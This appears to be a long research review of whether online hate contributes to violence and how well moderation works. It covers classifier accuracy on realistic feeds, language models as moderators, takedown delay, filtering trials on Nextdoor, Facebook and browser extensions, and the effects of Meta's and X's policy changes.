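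A shutdown could easily make violence worse. Rumours can still spread by word of mouth, but people can't go online to check them. People under attack lose a way to warn each other and call for help. Organizers of a peaceful march lose touch with the crowd, while a few neighbours can still plan an arson attack in person. Police and soldiers may be more brutal if witnesses can't share videos. Anger at the shutdown itself can also bring more people onto the streets.

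Moderation, if it works properly, removes calls to attack but leaves up warnings and corrections, whereas an internet shutdown blocks all of them. A rise in violence after a shutdown would therefore be weak evidence that moderation backfires. The German internet outages are also a poor guide to the effects of shutdowns, because they were accidental, mostly local and not a response to riots.

### What the systematic reviews found

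Systematic reviews pool many studies, so their findings should depend less on the design of any one study. Madriaza, Hassan and colleagues (2025) wrote *Exposure to hate in online and traditional media* for the Campbell Collaboration, which produces reviews of social policy research. They reviewed 55 studies published up to the end of 2021 and concluded that exposure to hate worsens attitudes toward the groups under attack, but doesn't increase support for political violence and does not seem to affect hate crimes directly.

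The conclusion about attitudes rests on eight experiments, in which exposure made attitudes more negative by 0.41 standard deviations on average. The confidence interval runs from 0.005 to 0.82, so it barely excludes zero. When the reviewers left out the most extreme study, the average fell to 0.19 and was no longer statistically significant. When they adjusted for studies that may have gone unpublished because they found nothing, the effect disappeared. That adjustment is unreliable with so few experiments, but the evidence for persuasion is still weaker than the review's summary suggests.

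Only two experiments, with 373 participants in all, measured support for political violence. In two surveys, people who had seen more hate were also more violent offline (a difference of 0.47 standard deviations), but violent people may seek out hateful material.

The hate crime result needs the most care. The pooled estimate is close to zero, at −0.016 standard deviations. It comes from just two studies with 480,964 observations in total, and Müller and Schwarz's main regression alone had 480,963. The null result therefore seems to rest largely on the German data in which they found a clear link.

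Both can be true because attacks are so rare. In the German data, the average attack rate is 0.038 and its standard deviation is about 1, since nearly every municipality has no attacks in nearly every week. A 35% rise in the average is therefore only 0.013 standard deviations, which is within the review's confidence interval of −0.094 to 0.063. The review doesn't prove that online hate has no effect on hate crime, because an effect that is small in standard deviations can still be a large percentage rise in attacks.

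An earlier Campbell review, *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes* (2022), found that exposure to radical content online had a large association with radical behaviour compared with other known risk factors, but rated the quality of the evidence as low. We can learn little from either review about countries at war. Only two of the 55 studies in the 2025 review had participants from outside the West.

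### What persuasion, signalling and coordination imply for moderation

If online hate adds to violence by persuading people, a platform would have to keep the share of views that go to hateful posts low for months or years before attitudes changed. Attacks would fall slowly, if at all, and the change should appear first in surveys designed to get around people's reluctance to admit prejudice. The quick rises in attacks in Germany and after Trump's tweets don't fit this explanation well, because few people become violent racists within a week. The posts more likely affected people who were already hostile.

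Signalling can work that fast, depending on who is speaking and how many people seem to agree. *Hate in the Tropics* (Marino-Fages and Martínez-Pozo, 2026) reports that after Jair Bolsonaro's surprise victory in Brazil's 2018 presidential election, hate speech on Twitter rose most in municipalities where he had received fewer votes. People there may have learned that their views were more popular nationally than among their neighbours. The study measured only tweets, so it doesn't show that anyone went on to attack people. The Russian survey is evidence against a general rule, since people in cities with more VK use were more reluctant to admit hostility.

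If signalling is the mechanism, a platform should worry most about posts by prominent people and the approving comments underneath them. Filtering could help even if the people whose posts are filtered never learn of it, because readers would see less support for hate. But the signal may also reach people through television or an election result, which a platform can't moderate.

Coordination calls for a different response. A message such as "eight o'clock behind the station, bring the others" would get a toxicity score near zero, so a classifier that removed every slur on the platform would still leave it up. A platform would do better to look for the groups in which people make such plans and close them quickly. Attacks by several people should then fall more than attacks by one person, as Jiménez Durán and colleagues found under the German law. Deleting ordinary hateful posts might still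 help a little, since such posts are one way for potential attackers to recognize each other, but only until they exchanged phone numbers or moved to a private chat.

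## Measuring how much hate the classifier catches, and how soon

Moderation can weaken the effect of online hate only by catching hateful posts before most readers see them, whether that effect works through persuasion, signalling or coordination. Published test scores overstate how well classifiers do this, because most test sets contain a far larger share of hateful posts than real feeds do.

### Why test scores are too high

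Hateful posts are so rare that collecting 1,000 of them might require paying people to read several hundred thousand ordinary posts. Most researchers instead search for slurs and the names of often-attacked groups, then label what they find. This enrichment gives them enough hate to train and test a classifier, but it inflates the classifier's scores.

Suppose a classifier has a recall of 60% and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless posts. On a test set of 1,000 hateful and 1,000 harmless posts, it would flag 600 hateful posts and 5 harmless ones, for a precision of 99%. On a platform with 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful, it would flag 600 hateful posts and 4,995 harmless ones. Its precision would be only about 11%, even though its error rates are the same, because the platform has far more harmless posts.

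Enriched sets also contain hate that is easier to spot. In *NaijaHate*, Tonneau, Quinta de Castro and colleagues (2024) labeled 35,976 Nigerian tweets, including about 1,600 picked by keyword and 30,000 drawn at random. More than 92% of the hateful tweets in the keyword sample contained one of the researchers' keywords, compared with about 6% in the random sample. A classifier could do well on the keyword sample by recognizing those keywords and still miss most hateful Nigerian tweets.

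The study scored classifiers by average precision. Researchers rank posts from highest to lowest score, calculate the share of posts so far that are hateful each time they reach another hateful one, and average those shares. A perfect ranking gets 100%, while a random one gets roughly the share of all posts that are hateful. The best classifiers reached about 90% on a set of high-scoring tweets, half of them hateful, but only 34% on the random tweets, of which 0.16% were hateful. Perspective fell from 60% to 4%, and GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI language model, fell from 60% to 3%. The random sample had only 49 hateful tweets, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the drop is too large to be due to chance.

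Some of the errors came from American training data. A Hausa greeting meaning "How are you" contains a word that is an antisemitic slur in the United States, and a model trained on American posts gave the greeting very high hate scores.

*HateDay* (Tonneau, Liu and colleagues, 2024) found the same gap in many more languages. Its dataset has 20,000 random tweets for each of eight languages and four English-speaking countries, all from 21 September 2022 and each labeled by three people. Average precision across the models was 87.2% on functional tests, which check how a classifier handles known difficulties, 40% on existing academic datasets, and 9.4% on the random tweets. In English, Perspective scored 95%, 59% and 10%, respectively.

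The best models averaged 23.1% for the five European languages, and 9.3% for Arabic, Indonesian and Turkish. The amount of labeled data for a language did not correlate significantly with the score. Scores were higher where academic datasets covered the same targets of hate as real tweets (a correlation of 0.76, from only twelve languages and countries). English has the most data, but much of the hate in the English sample was political, and the academic datasets contain little political hate. A platform preparing for conflict in a country may therefore gain more from examples of hate against that country's minorities than from a larger general dataset.

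Recall also depends on what annotators count as hate. HateDay estimated that 0.7% of posts were hateful, while the 2026 audit, which used tweets from the same day, estimated 0.29%. One likely reason is that HateDay counted attacks on political groups, such as supporters of Germany's Greens, whereas the audit followed Twitter's policy. A platform can raise its measured recall by adopting a narrower definition.

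### Choosing a threshold

A platform that finds 11% precision too low can raise its threshold. The table shows the results of a lower and a higher threshold on the same invented feed of 1,000,000 posts, of which 1,000 are hateful.

| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | 60% | 20% |
| Harmless posts wrongly flagged | 0.5% (4,995) | 0.002% (20) |
| Hateful posts flagged | 600 | 200 |
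| Hateful posts missed | 400 | 800 |
| Precision | 11% | 91% |
| Fall in exposure if removal comes after half the views | 30% | 10% |

The last row is recall times the share of views still to come, so the higher threshold gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1. This assumes that all hateful posts are equally popular. If the platform mostly catches unpopular ones, exposure falls by less. Tonneau and colleagues found in the 2026 audit that hateful tweets that quickly drew a lot of engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear than others.

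Human reviewers ease the trade-off because they can discard the false alarms. Tonneau and colleagues estimated that reviewers could catch 60% of hateful tweets in Nigeria by reading the top-scoring 1% of tweets, or about 9,200 a day. This would take about 35 people if each checked 100 tweets an hour for eight hours and three reviewers checked every tweet. Catching 76% would take ten times as many people.

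Larger languages need many more reviewers, but the cost may still be affordable. Using the same reviewing speed, Tonneau and colleagues estimated that Twitter could have prevented 80% of exposure to hate in English for about 1.3% of its annual revenue. Their simulation assumes that reviewers act soon after a tweet is posted and recognize every hateful tweet they read, so the real cost could be higher. Twitter also distributed its reviewers very unevenly across languages. At the staffing levels Twitter reported, the simulation showed a meaningful reduction in exposure for English, French and German, but almost none for Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese.

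### Language models as moderators

Tests so far do not show that a large language model can moderate hate by itself, although it can follow a written policy and may understand context that an older classifier would miss. In the 2026 audit, Tonneau and colleagues gave GPT-5.1, a much later OpenAI model, a definition of hate speech and asked it to label each tweet as hateful or not. It reached high recall only with very low precision.

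The prompt may have caused some of the false alarms, since its definition of hate included even "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group. The model also gave only yes-or-no answers, so there was no threshold to raise. A narrower definition might have produced fewer false alarms, though probably with lower recall.

That audit covered none of the main languages of Ethiopia or Myanmar. The most detailed test for Ethiopia is *AfriHate* (Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues, 2025), in which native speakers labeled tweets in 15 African languages as hateful, abusive or neutral. The researchers compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with a much smaller model they trained on the labeled tweets. The scores below are macro F1, which takes the harmonic mean of precision and recall for each category and averages the three results.

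| Language | Share of tweets labeled hateful | GPT-4o, no examples | GPT-4o, 20 examples | Small trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amharic | 45% | 62 | 68 | 75 |
| Afaan Oromo | 46% | 60 | 72 | 78 |
| Tigrinya | 58% | 46 | 60 | 78 |
| Somali | 8% | 63 | 66 | 72 |

The small model did better in all four languages, with the largest gap in Tigrinya. When given no examples, Llama 3.1 70B, a language model that anyone can download, scored between 27 and 36, not much better than guessing. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models probably do better.

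Even the trained model's scores are unreliable. In *AfroXLMR-Social* (2025), a closely related model scored only 56 on the same Tigrinya dataset, despite extra training on African social media posts. Differences in training can apparently change the score by 20 points.

A larger problem is that Muhammad and colleagues used keywords to collect the tweets, so nearly half of the Amharic ones are hateful. GPT-4o's F1 in Amharic was 68 for the hateful category alone. If its precision and recall were both 68%, it wrongly flagged about 27% of the tweets that weren't hateful. With the same error rates, in a feed where one post in 1,000 is hateful, fewer than 3 in every 1,000 flagged posts would be hateful. The true share would be higher, because tweets that contain hate keywords are easier to mistake for hate than ordinary talk about football or the weather, but how much higher can't be measured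 with tweets chosen by keyword. Muhammad and colleagues warn against using models trained on their data for automated removal.

Burmese has the same problem. *BURMESE-SAN* (Aung, Montalan and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models detect toxicity, using 200 hateful and 200 clean texts. The test kept the misspellings that people use to get past filters, which makes it more realistic, but left out sentences whose ambiguous wording could obscure the right label, which a moderator would struggle with most. Across all the benchmark's Burmese tasks, including translation and summarizing, newer models and models with extra training on Southeast Asian languages did clearly better, so progress is likely. The test can't show how many false alarms a model would raise on a real Burmese feed.

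To measure its classifier's recall in Amharic or Burmese, a platform would have to pay native speakers to label a random sample of posts. If one post in 1,000 is hateful, a sample of 100,000 would contain about 100 hateful posts, enough to estimate recall to within about 10 percentage points. Labeling that many posts would be expensive for a university but not for a company of Meta's size.

### How long a post stays up

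The table's assumption that posts are removed after half their views may be optimistic. *Delayed takedown of illegal content on social media makes moderation ineffective* (Truong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) simulates how illegal posts spread through a network of 10,006 accounts, based on real Twitter follower links. At each step, a simulated user either writes a new post or reposts one from the feed, favouring posts that are appealing, popular and recent. The platform removes the same proportion of the remaining illegal posts at each step, so if half are gone after two days, three-quarters are gone after four.

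Removing illegal content in less than about nine hours on average cut both the amount of it and people's exposure to it by 95% or more. With an average delay of one day, exposure fell by only about 60%. With delays beyond 46 days, removal made no difference because people had already seen and shared the posts.

Truong and colleagues compared these results with removals that platforms logged in an EU database in 2024. They estimated that half of the illegal posts that platforms eventually removed were gone after 4 days on TikTok, 21 on Facebook and 198 on YouTube. These estimates are very rough, and a different way of fitting the same data gave 1,221 days for TikTok and 390 for Facebook. Posts removed as illegal are also unusual, since platforms mostly cite their own rules when they remove something. Facebook cited illegality in 8,613 of its 488 million logged decisions.

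The simulation doesn't distinguish hate from scams or pirated films, and it assumes that illegal posts are no more appealing than legal ones. If hateful posts spread faster than average, delay does more damage. In an earlier model of viral misinformation, which Truong and colleagues cite, removal within half an hour cut prevalence by 94%, but removal after four hours cut it by only 56%. During a riot, a platform probably has closer to half an hour than four hours to act.

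The simulated platform also eventually finds every illegal post. A real platform misses some, so its recall limits the benefit of speed. If it finds only 20% of hateful posts but acts fast enough to prevent 60% of their views, total exposure falls by about 12%.

Some laws set a deadline for removal, such as 24 hours, counted from when someone notifies the platform. Most platforms already report a median of less than 24 hours from notice to removal, so such a deadline would change little. A very short deadline gives reviewers less time to check a report, which leads to more mistaken removals. Most of the delay seems to come before anyone reports the post, so an evaluator should ask whether a platform measures removal time from posting or from the first complaint.

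### Hateful posts with low scores

Fast moderation doesn't help if the classifier scores a dangerous post below the threshold for removal. *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* lists several tweets with their Perspective scores. A tweet that swore at the 60 million Americans who had voted for something "racist" and "hateful" scored 0.96. Another proposed putting gay people, Black people, Mexicans and others on an island together, and scored 0.57. A platform using the common threshold of 0.8 would remove only the first.

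Violent posts can also contain no slurs or swear words. In the 2026 audit, one of the violent tweets still online after five months read, in a lightly reworded translation, "We love Russians with holes in them."

Coded slurs are hard to catch because the same word can be friendly in one place and insulting in another. *Aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south, according to Muhammad and colleagues. In another example, a Tigrinya tweet asked whether Tigrayans had no one like Bismarck, who unified Germany. Their annotators labeled it as ethnic hate, for reasons an outsider would hardly guess. People can also invent a new code word in an afternoon, while a classifier may need hundreds of labeled examples to learn it.

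False rumours pose a different problem, because a toxicity classifier scores a post's wording and can't tell whether the post is true. In an invented example, someone writes, "I saw men from the camp at the well last night, and now two children are sick." The post insults nobody and would probably score close to zero, but in a tense town it could set off an attack on the camp. A better classifier wouldn't solve this, because somebody has to find out whether the post is a rumour or a real warning.

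Calm statements that present a group as a threat are the hardest to separate from ordinary political argument. "They have twice as many children as we do, and in twenty years this will be their town" contains no abuse, but a reader who believes it may come to see violence as self-defence. Newspaper columns about immigration contain similar claims, so a threshold low enough to catch such posts would also remove much legitimate argument. Telling a language model to look for implied hostility may not solve this, because GPT-5.1 had low precision with a prompt of that kind.

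Annotators who label posts for hate don't usually judge whether claims are true, so when a classifier misses a false rumour, researchers often don't count it as a miss in calculating recall. A classifier could find every post labelled hateful and still miss a rumour that starts a riot.

### What deletion takes out of a debate

Some false alarms are posts that describe or condemn hate, as Rosen acknowledged. One of the harmless tweets that HateDay's classifiers ranked as most hateful asked whether a political scientist had called Ukrainians "subhumans".

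*The Content Moderator's Dilemma*, in its March 2026 version, measures how deletion changes a debate as a whole. The researchers took 5 million political tweets from the United States and used a language model to turn each into a list of 768 numbers, so that tweets with similar meanings got similar numbers. They then compared the full set with what remained after they deleted the toxic tweets, using the Bhattacharyya distance:

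D = ⅛ (μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ₁ − μ₂) + ½ ln [det Σ / √(det Σ₁ × det Σ₂)]

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average positions of the tweets before and after deletion. Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which describe how widely the tweets are spread, and Σ is the average of the two. The distance is zero if neither the average nor the spread changes.

Deleting tweets at random left the distance close to zero. Deleting those with a toxicity score above 0.8, about 3% of the total, changed the debate as much as deleting 4 of its 67 topics at random, which would have removed about 6% of tweets. Around 96% of the change came from a narrower range of content, because deletion mostly removed unusual tweets. Tweets that insulted politicians were affected most, but discussions of racism and of Black Lives Matter also lost many tweets.

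A large distance shows that deleting content by toxicity score removes certain subjects along with the abuse. It doesn't prove that the debate got worse, because the measure treats every loss alike, whether the deleted content is Nazi propaganda or a furious complaint about police violence.

The researchers also tried rephrasing toxic tweets instead of deleting them. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write a politer version of every tweet that scored above 0.5. The average toxicity of these tweets fell from 0.71 to 0.26, and the debate changed less than when the researchers deleted them. Rephrasing had little advantage over deletion for the most toxic tweets, since many contained only an insult. The advantage grew as the researchers lowered the threshold and included tweets that contained more than an insult.

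But a lower toxicity score can be misleading when the goal is to prevent conflict. The politer version of the island tweet still puts minorities on an island, but with the terms "LGBTQ+ individuals" and "Black people". Another tweet sarcastically thanked the Auschwitz Museum for its hospitality toward Jews, and the rewritten version keeps the thanks and a hashtag praising Hitler. A platform that rephrased such posts could report a large drop in toxicity while its users kept reading the same hostile ideas. The researchers' model predicted slightly more likes and retweets for the rewritten tweets, so the ideas might reach more people.

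## Testing whether filtering changes what people see and post

If a classifier catches most offensive posts and the platform hides them immediately, users see less abuse. They may still write as much of it as before, so the platform may be hiding hostility without reducing it. Researchers have tested the effects of filtering on Nextdoor, on Facebook and with a browser extension, and their results differ.

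### Two trials on Nextdoor

Nextdoor members join with their real name and home address and talk mainly to people who live nearby. Grüning and Katsaros analysed two trials there, each with 100,000 members, half of whom got a filter.

The first test began in the United States in August 2022. Nextdoor hid a comment only if a member had reported it and a model predicted that community moderators would vote to remove it. Members could switch the filter off, but they did so less than 1% of the times they saw the option. Views of offensive comments fell by only 12% because comments stayed visible until someone reported them. About one in 50 of the comments that Nextdoor eventually filtered had been up for more than a week.

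In the second trial, from 28 November 2023, Perspective instead scored English posts and comments almost as soon as members published them. Members with the filter, who lived in the United States, Canada, Britain and Australia, no longer saw anything in their newsfeed that scored 0.70 or more. Nextdoor also held back notifications that would have led them to such posts. They viewed offensive posts 95% less often and offensive comments about 70% less often.

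Over the next 60 days, these members visited, read and wrote about as much as members without the filter, and the number of offensive posts and comments they wrote did not change significantly. The only other difference was that the average toxicity of the comments they read fell by 4.8%, compared with 2.6% in the control group. The first trial found no significant change in any of eleven outcomes besides views of offensive comments.

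These null results are stronger evidence about visits than about offensive writing. Grüning and Katsaros calculated that they could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 standard deviations. For visits in the second trial, that is about 7% of the average, so they would probably have noticed if the filter had driven many people away. Offensive comments are much rarer. Members wrote an average of 0.002 each, with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so an effect of 0.02 standard deviations is 0.001 comments, or half the average. The trial could easily have missed a 25% fall in offensive comments.

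Grüning and Katsaros also ran Bayesian tests, which weigh the evidence for an effect against the evidence for none, on random samples of 1,000 members. Nearly all favoured no effect. But in the second trial, the test also favoured no effect on views of offensive comments, even though the filter had cut those views by 70%. The samples were evidently too small, so the Bayesian results add little evidence.

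The filter also had very little to hide from most members. In a subset of 40,000 members from the second trial, 69% had not visited Nextdoor in the previous 30 days, and 93% had seen no offensive content in that time. Judging by the averages for the whole trial, the filter hid about one in every 1,000 posts and comments members would otherwise have seen. The 2,828 members of the subset who had seen offensive content showed no change in behaviour either, but only fairly large changes would be detectable in a group of that size.

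The trials make it less plausible that a quiet filter would reduce violence by making ordinary users much less abusive and so reducing the abuse that everyone else sees. They provide little evidence about the other ways a filter could help. Neither trial measured members' views of any group or anything that happened offline. Someone could stop believing that nearby refugees are dangerous and still post at the same rate. And because Nextdoor assigned individual members to the filter, abusive posts still had an audience in the control group, so the trials don't show what people who write abusive posts would do if nobody answered them.

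### Deleting and hiding comments on Facebook

Commenters may react more strongly to having a comment removed than readers do to not seeing it. In *Automated Content Moderation Increases Adherence to Community Guidelines*, Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2023) studied 412 million public comments written in English by adult Facebook users in the United States between June and August 2022. One of the three worked at Meta.

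A Facebook classifier scored each comment for violence and incitement. If the score passed a threshold, Facebook hid the comment from readers unless they chose to see all comments. If the score passed a higher threshold, Facebook deleted the comment and sent the author a warning. Authors who had already broken the rules recently also could not post for 24 hours.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues studied Facebook's comment deletions with a regression discontinuity design, which compares cases just above a cutoff with cases just below it. Comparing people whose comments are deleted with everyone else would be misleading, because the first group is more abusive to begin with. If the deletion threshold were 0.90 (Facebook's real thresholds are not public), a comment that scored 0.901 would be hardly any worse than one that scored 0.899, but Facebook would be far more likely to delete it. If people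 whose comments scored just above the threshold then break the rules less often than those whose comments scored just below it, deletion is the likely reason.

The threshold doesn't decide every case. User reports can lead Facebook to delete a comment below it, and other systems can spare a comment above it. The researchers corrected for this with a division:

effect of one deletion = jump in later rule-breaking at the threshold ÷ jump in the share of comments deleted at the threshold

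Suppose Facebook deletes 10% of comments just below the threshold and 70% of those just above it, and people whose comments were just above it later commit 0.06 fewer violations on average than people whose comments were just below. Only 60% of the first group lost a comment because of the threshold, so the effect of one deletion is 0.06 ÷ 0.6, or 0.1 fewer violations. Few comments lie exactly at the threshold, so the researchers used those within 5 percentage points of it and gave the closest ones the most weight.

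For people without a recent violation, deletion led to 0.12 fewer violations over the following week, about half the average of 0.23 among authors just below the threshold. These people also wrote 4.6 fewer comments, against an average of 13. After four weeks the researchers could no longer detect a drop in commenting, but the drop in violations remained.

Deleting a comment also reduced later violations by about 0.9 in threads that had up to 20 comments at that point, compared with an average of 1.5 in threads where the comment fell just below the deletion threshold. The effect was nearly as large when the researchers excluded the original commenter's later comments. They found no significant effect in longer threads, where any single comment is easier to overlook.

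Hiding a comment had no detectable effect on any of these outcomes. For authors without a recent violation, the estimated effect in the first week was 0.007 more violations, with a confidence interval from 0.011 fewer to 0.026 more. This interval rules out an effect close in size to that of deleting a comment.

The obvious explanation, which Grüning and Katsaros favour, is that only deletion came with a warning, but the study didn't test the warning separately. Facebook also deleted higher-scoring comments than it hid, and some readers could still find the hidden ones. The warning can't directly explain why other people in the thread behaved better, because they saw no sign of the deletion. They may have behaved better because they had one less provocation to answer. A trial could settle whether the warning matters by hiding comments and telling only a random half of the people who wrote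 them, which Grüning and Katsaros say still needs to be done.

The researchers counted a violation whenever Facebook hid or deleted a later comment, so an author who learned to word threats in ways the classifier missed would appear to have reformed. They analysed the data only in aggregate and didn't read individual comments to check for this.

### Hiding toxic posts with a browser extension

Researchers can also filter what people see without a platform's help. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people in the summer of 2022, mostly through Twitter advertisements, and had them install a browser extension. For 391 of them, chosen at random, the extension hid posts and comments on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube that scored above 0.3 on a toxicity classifier. A score of 0.3 means that about three in ten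 people would call the text toxic. The extension ran this filter for six weeks, usually hiding text in less than half a second and without notifying users. It hid 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown these users in their browsers, and the average toxicity of what they saw fell by 73%.

The average toxicity of what they posted also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, with no significant change on YouTube. In ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), a co-author suggests this could produce a "multiplier", because people who see less abuse write less of it, which then reduces what others see.

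Filtering had a commercial cost, since people in the filtered group spent 9% less time on Facebook and saw 27% fewer advertisements there. They spent an extra 1.8 minutes a day on other sites, mainly social media such as Reddit, where the extension hid nothing. This is a mild form of displacement, in which only the readers move, not the hateful posts. In the abstract of a May 2026 revision, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues report the same pattern for engagement, people's own toxicity and use of other platforms.

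People's own posts may have become less toxic because the extension hid much of what would have provoked angry replies, rather than because people became less hostile. In a survey after the trial, the filtered group rated a set of toxic posts about as toxic as the control group did, so there was no sign that the filter had changed their standards. However, only about half of the participants answered, and the survey could have missed a small change.

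People who like hateful posts may also counteract a filter by sharing more of the ones they still see. In an experiment with 8 million users of an Indian video platform, Kalra (2025) found that a randomly ordered feed cut exposure to toxic posts by 27%, but users shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw.

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer trial in which an extension hid toxic posts on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks, once during the 2024 American election campaign and once in 2025. Among the 664 people analysed, symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations in the filtered group. Hiding a similar amount of content at random had no such effect. The filtered group also reported more loneliness, perhaps because the extension had hidden some of what their friends and political allies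 were arguing about.

The same participants answered questions about political violence, which brings this trial closer to real-world conflict than any of the others. The registration for *Social Media Toxicity and Political Attitudes* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024) lists support for partisan violence as a primary outcome. The questions include whether it is ever acceptable to send threatening messages to the other party's leaders, and whether violence would be justified if that party won more elections. The researchers plan to report the results in a separate paper. They had planned to recruit about 2,500 people to detect an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the estimate for violence is only as precise as the one for mental health, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.14 standard deviations or more, so a null result would not rule out a smaller effect.

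### Why the results differ

The studies changed different things for different people.

| | Nextdoor, second trial | Facebook comments | Browser extension, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour the researchers measured | Readers with the filter | Authors of moderated comments, and others in the thread | Readers with the filter |
| How much they hid or deleted | About 0.1% of what readers would have seen | One comment | 6.6% of what readers would have seen |
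| Whether authors were told | No | Only after deletion | No |
| Change in offensive writing | None detected, but a fall of a quarter could go unnoticed | About half as many violations after deletion, no change after hiding | Average toxicity down 25% to 30% |

The extension hid a share of what people would otherwise have read that was more than 60 times the share hidden by Nextdoor's filter, partly because its threshold was lower and partly because Twitter is much ruder than a neighbourhood network. The extension trial also measured the average toxicity of what people wrote, which falls when someone writes a mildly irritated reply instead of a sneering one, whereas Grüning and Katsaros counted only posts and comments that scored 0.60 or more. They would probably have missed a 25% reduction in such comments.

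The null result for hiding comments on Facebook is compatible with the extension's effect because Facebook's intervention was much smaller. When one comment is hidden, its author isn't told and what other people read barely changes. The extension hid toxic posts for six weeks, so people saw far fewer posts that they might have answered angrily.

The effect of deletion with a warning is the more convincing of the two positive results. It comes from the ordinary operation of a large platform, and the estimates are precise. The extension trial had 742 self-selected participants, and the effect on their own toxicity is only moderately certain. A platform that wants users to write less abuse should therefore tell them when it deletes their comments. This advice applies to people who lose their temper in a comment section, but none of these studies could observe how organizers of attacks respond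 to a warning.

### Meta eases its moderation

Researchers can also test the effect of moderation when a platform cuts it back. If moderation keeps hostility down, hostility should then rise.

On 7 January 2025, Meta announced changes that it said would allow more speech and reduce mistakes. It raised its thresholds, began waiting for user reports on less severe violations, and loosened its hate speech rules. It also brought political content back into people's feeds and moved moderation teams from California to Texas, according to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, notes in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that the new hate speech rules applied worldwide immediately, while other changes began in the United States. It warned that enforcement could stop in 97% of key policy areas.

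Meta's figures since then show no comparable collapse. In the first report after the change, most kinds of violating content made up about the same share of views as before, although Meta was removing less. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted two exceptions on Facebook: violent and graphic content, and bullying and harassment. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) then reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by more than 75%. Part of that fall follows automatically from removing less. If Meta deleted half as many posts with the same precision, it would wrongly delete half as many.

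Violent and graphic content rose from about 0.06% of views on Facebook before the January changes to 0.20% to 0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, and Meta attributes the most recent part of the rise to "real world events". The category covers gory images, such as footage from a war, and does not measure threats. Part of the earlier rise may also come from changes in measurement. The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes* quotes a 2025 report in which Meta said that increases in several categories were largely due to changes in how its reviewers labeled the samples. The tripling is therefore weak evidence that the January changes made Facebook more violent.

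The flat figure for hate speech should be read just as cautiously, because Meta changed its definition of hate speech along with its enforcement. Suppose 0.03% of views went to hateful posts in 2024, and 0.04% in 2025 under the same rules. If the new rules allowed the posts behind a quarter of those 2025 views, Meta would report 0.03% in both years. To make a fair comparison, it would have to label a sample from 2025 using the 2024 rules.

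Later comparisons will be even harder. Meta will use AI tools to help measure prevalence starting with its next reports, so a change in the figures could come from the new method. Meta also moved from quarterly to half-yearly reports in 2026, according to its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so there will be fewer data points for judging a trend.

### Abuse of American politicians

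The Center for Countering Digital Hate published its own count in June 2026, which Ynetnews used to report that hateful comments aimed at American politicians had risen more than fourfold. The Star's *Watchdog* (2026) reports that comments inciting violence against President Trump also surged, including one that said he "deserves a bullet through his head".

The total number of comments in the sample also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million, so the count exaggerates how much more hateful the comments became.

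| | Before the change | After the change | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comments in the sample | 2.2 million | 5.6 million | 2.5 times |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | just over 30,000 | 4.3 times |
| Hateful comments per 1,000 | 3.1 | 5.4 | 1.7 times |

If the rate had stayed the same, the extra comments would have raised the count to about 17,600. The count still matters to politicians and their staff, who now have to read four times as much abuse and decide which threats to take seriously. But the rate better indicates whether weaker moderation changed the tone of the discussion, and it rose by about 70%, which is a large increase.

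Weaker moderation may not have caused all of it. Meta was also putting more political content into people's feeds, which probably drew new commenters to politicians' pages, and some of them may have been angrier than the regulars. A new president took office less than two weeks after the announcement, and people tend to direct their anger at whoever holds power. Comparing these pages with the same politicians' pages on a platform that hadn't changed its rules would help separate these causes.

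When researchers collect the comments can also distort such a count. If they download old and new comments on the same day, Meta has had longer to delete the old ones, so the earlier period looks less toxic than it was.

Meta replied that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025". Both sides could be right, because Meta's figure is a share of all views across its platforms. Comments on politicians' posts account for so few of those views that abuse there could rise sharply without noticeably changing the overall figure. The looser rules also applied for almost all of 2025, so Meta's statement offers little comparison with the period before them.

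Relying on user reports works only if the platform acts on them. In January and February 2026, researchers from the Anti-Defamation League, an American organization that fights antisemitism, reported 253 accounts and posts linked to white supremacist networks, terrorist organizations or sellers of Nazi merchandise to Instagram. Instagram removed 19 of them, or 7.5%, and in 20 cases replied that it lacked the capacity to review the report, according to Israel National News. The researchers chose the cases and judged that they broke the rules. The result suggests that user reports are a poor substitute for proactive detection, but it can't show that Instagram got worse without a similar test from before 2025.

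### Hateful posts and hateful views on X

Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, then dismissed much of its staff and restored many suspended accounts. In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) found that the weekly rate of hate speech was about 50% higher than in the months before the purchase and stayed high until at least May 2023. The number of likes on hateful posts doubled. The rise began shortly before Musk took over, and the researchers caution that they can't attribute it to any particular policy.

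Musk had claimed the opposite in November 2022, saying that views of hate speech were a third lower than before a spike around the purchase. The two claims use different measures, one counting posts and the other counting views. X's stated policy is to limit the reach of hateful posts more often than to delete them, which could lead to more posts but fewer views. If 1,000 hateful posts with 100 views each became 1,500 posts with 50 views each, posts would rise by 50% and total views would fall by 25%.

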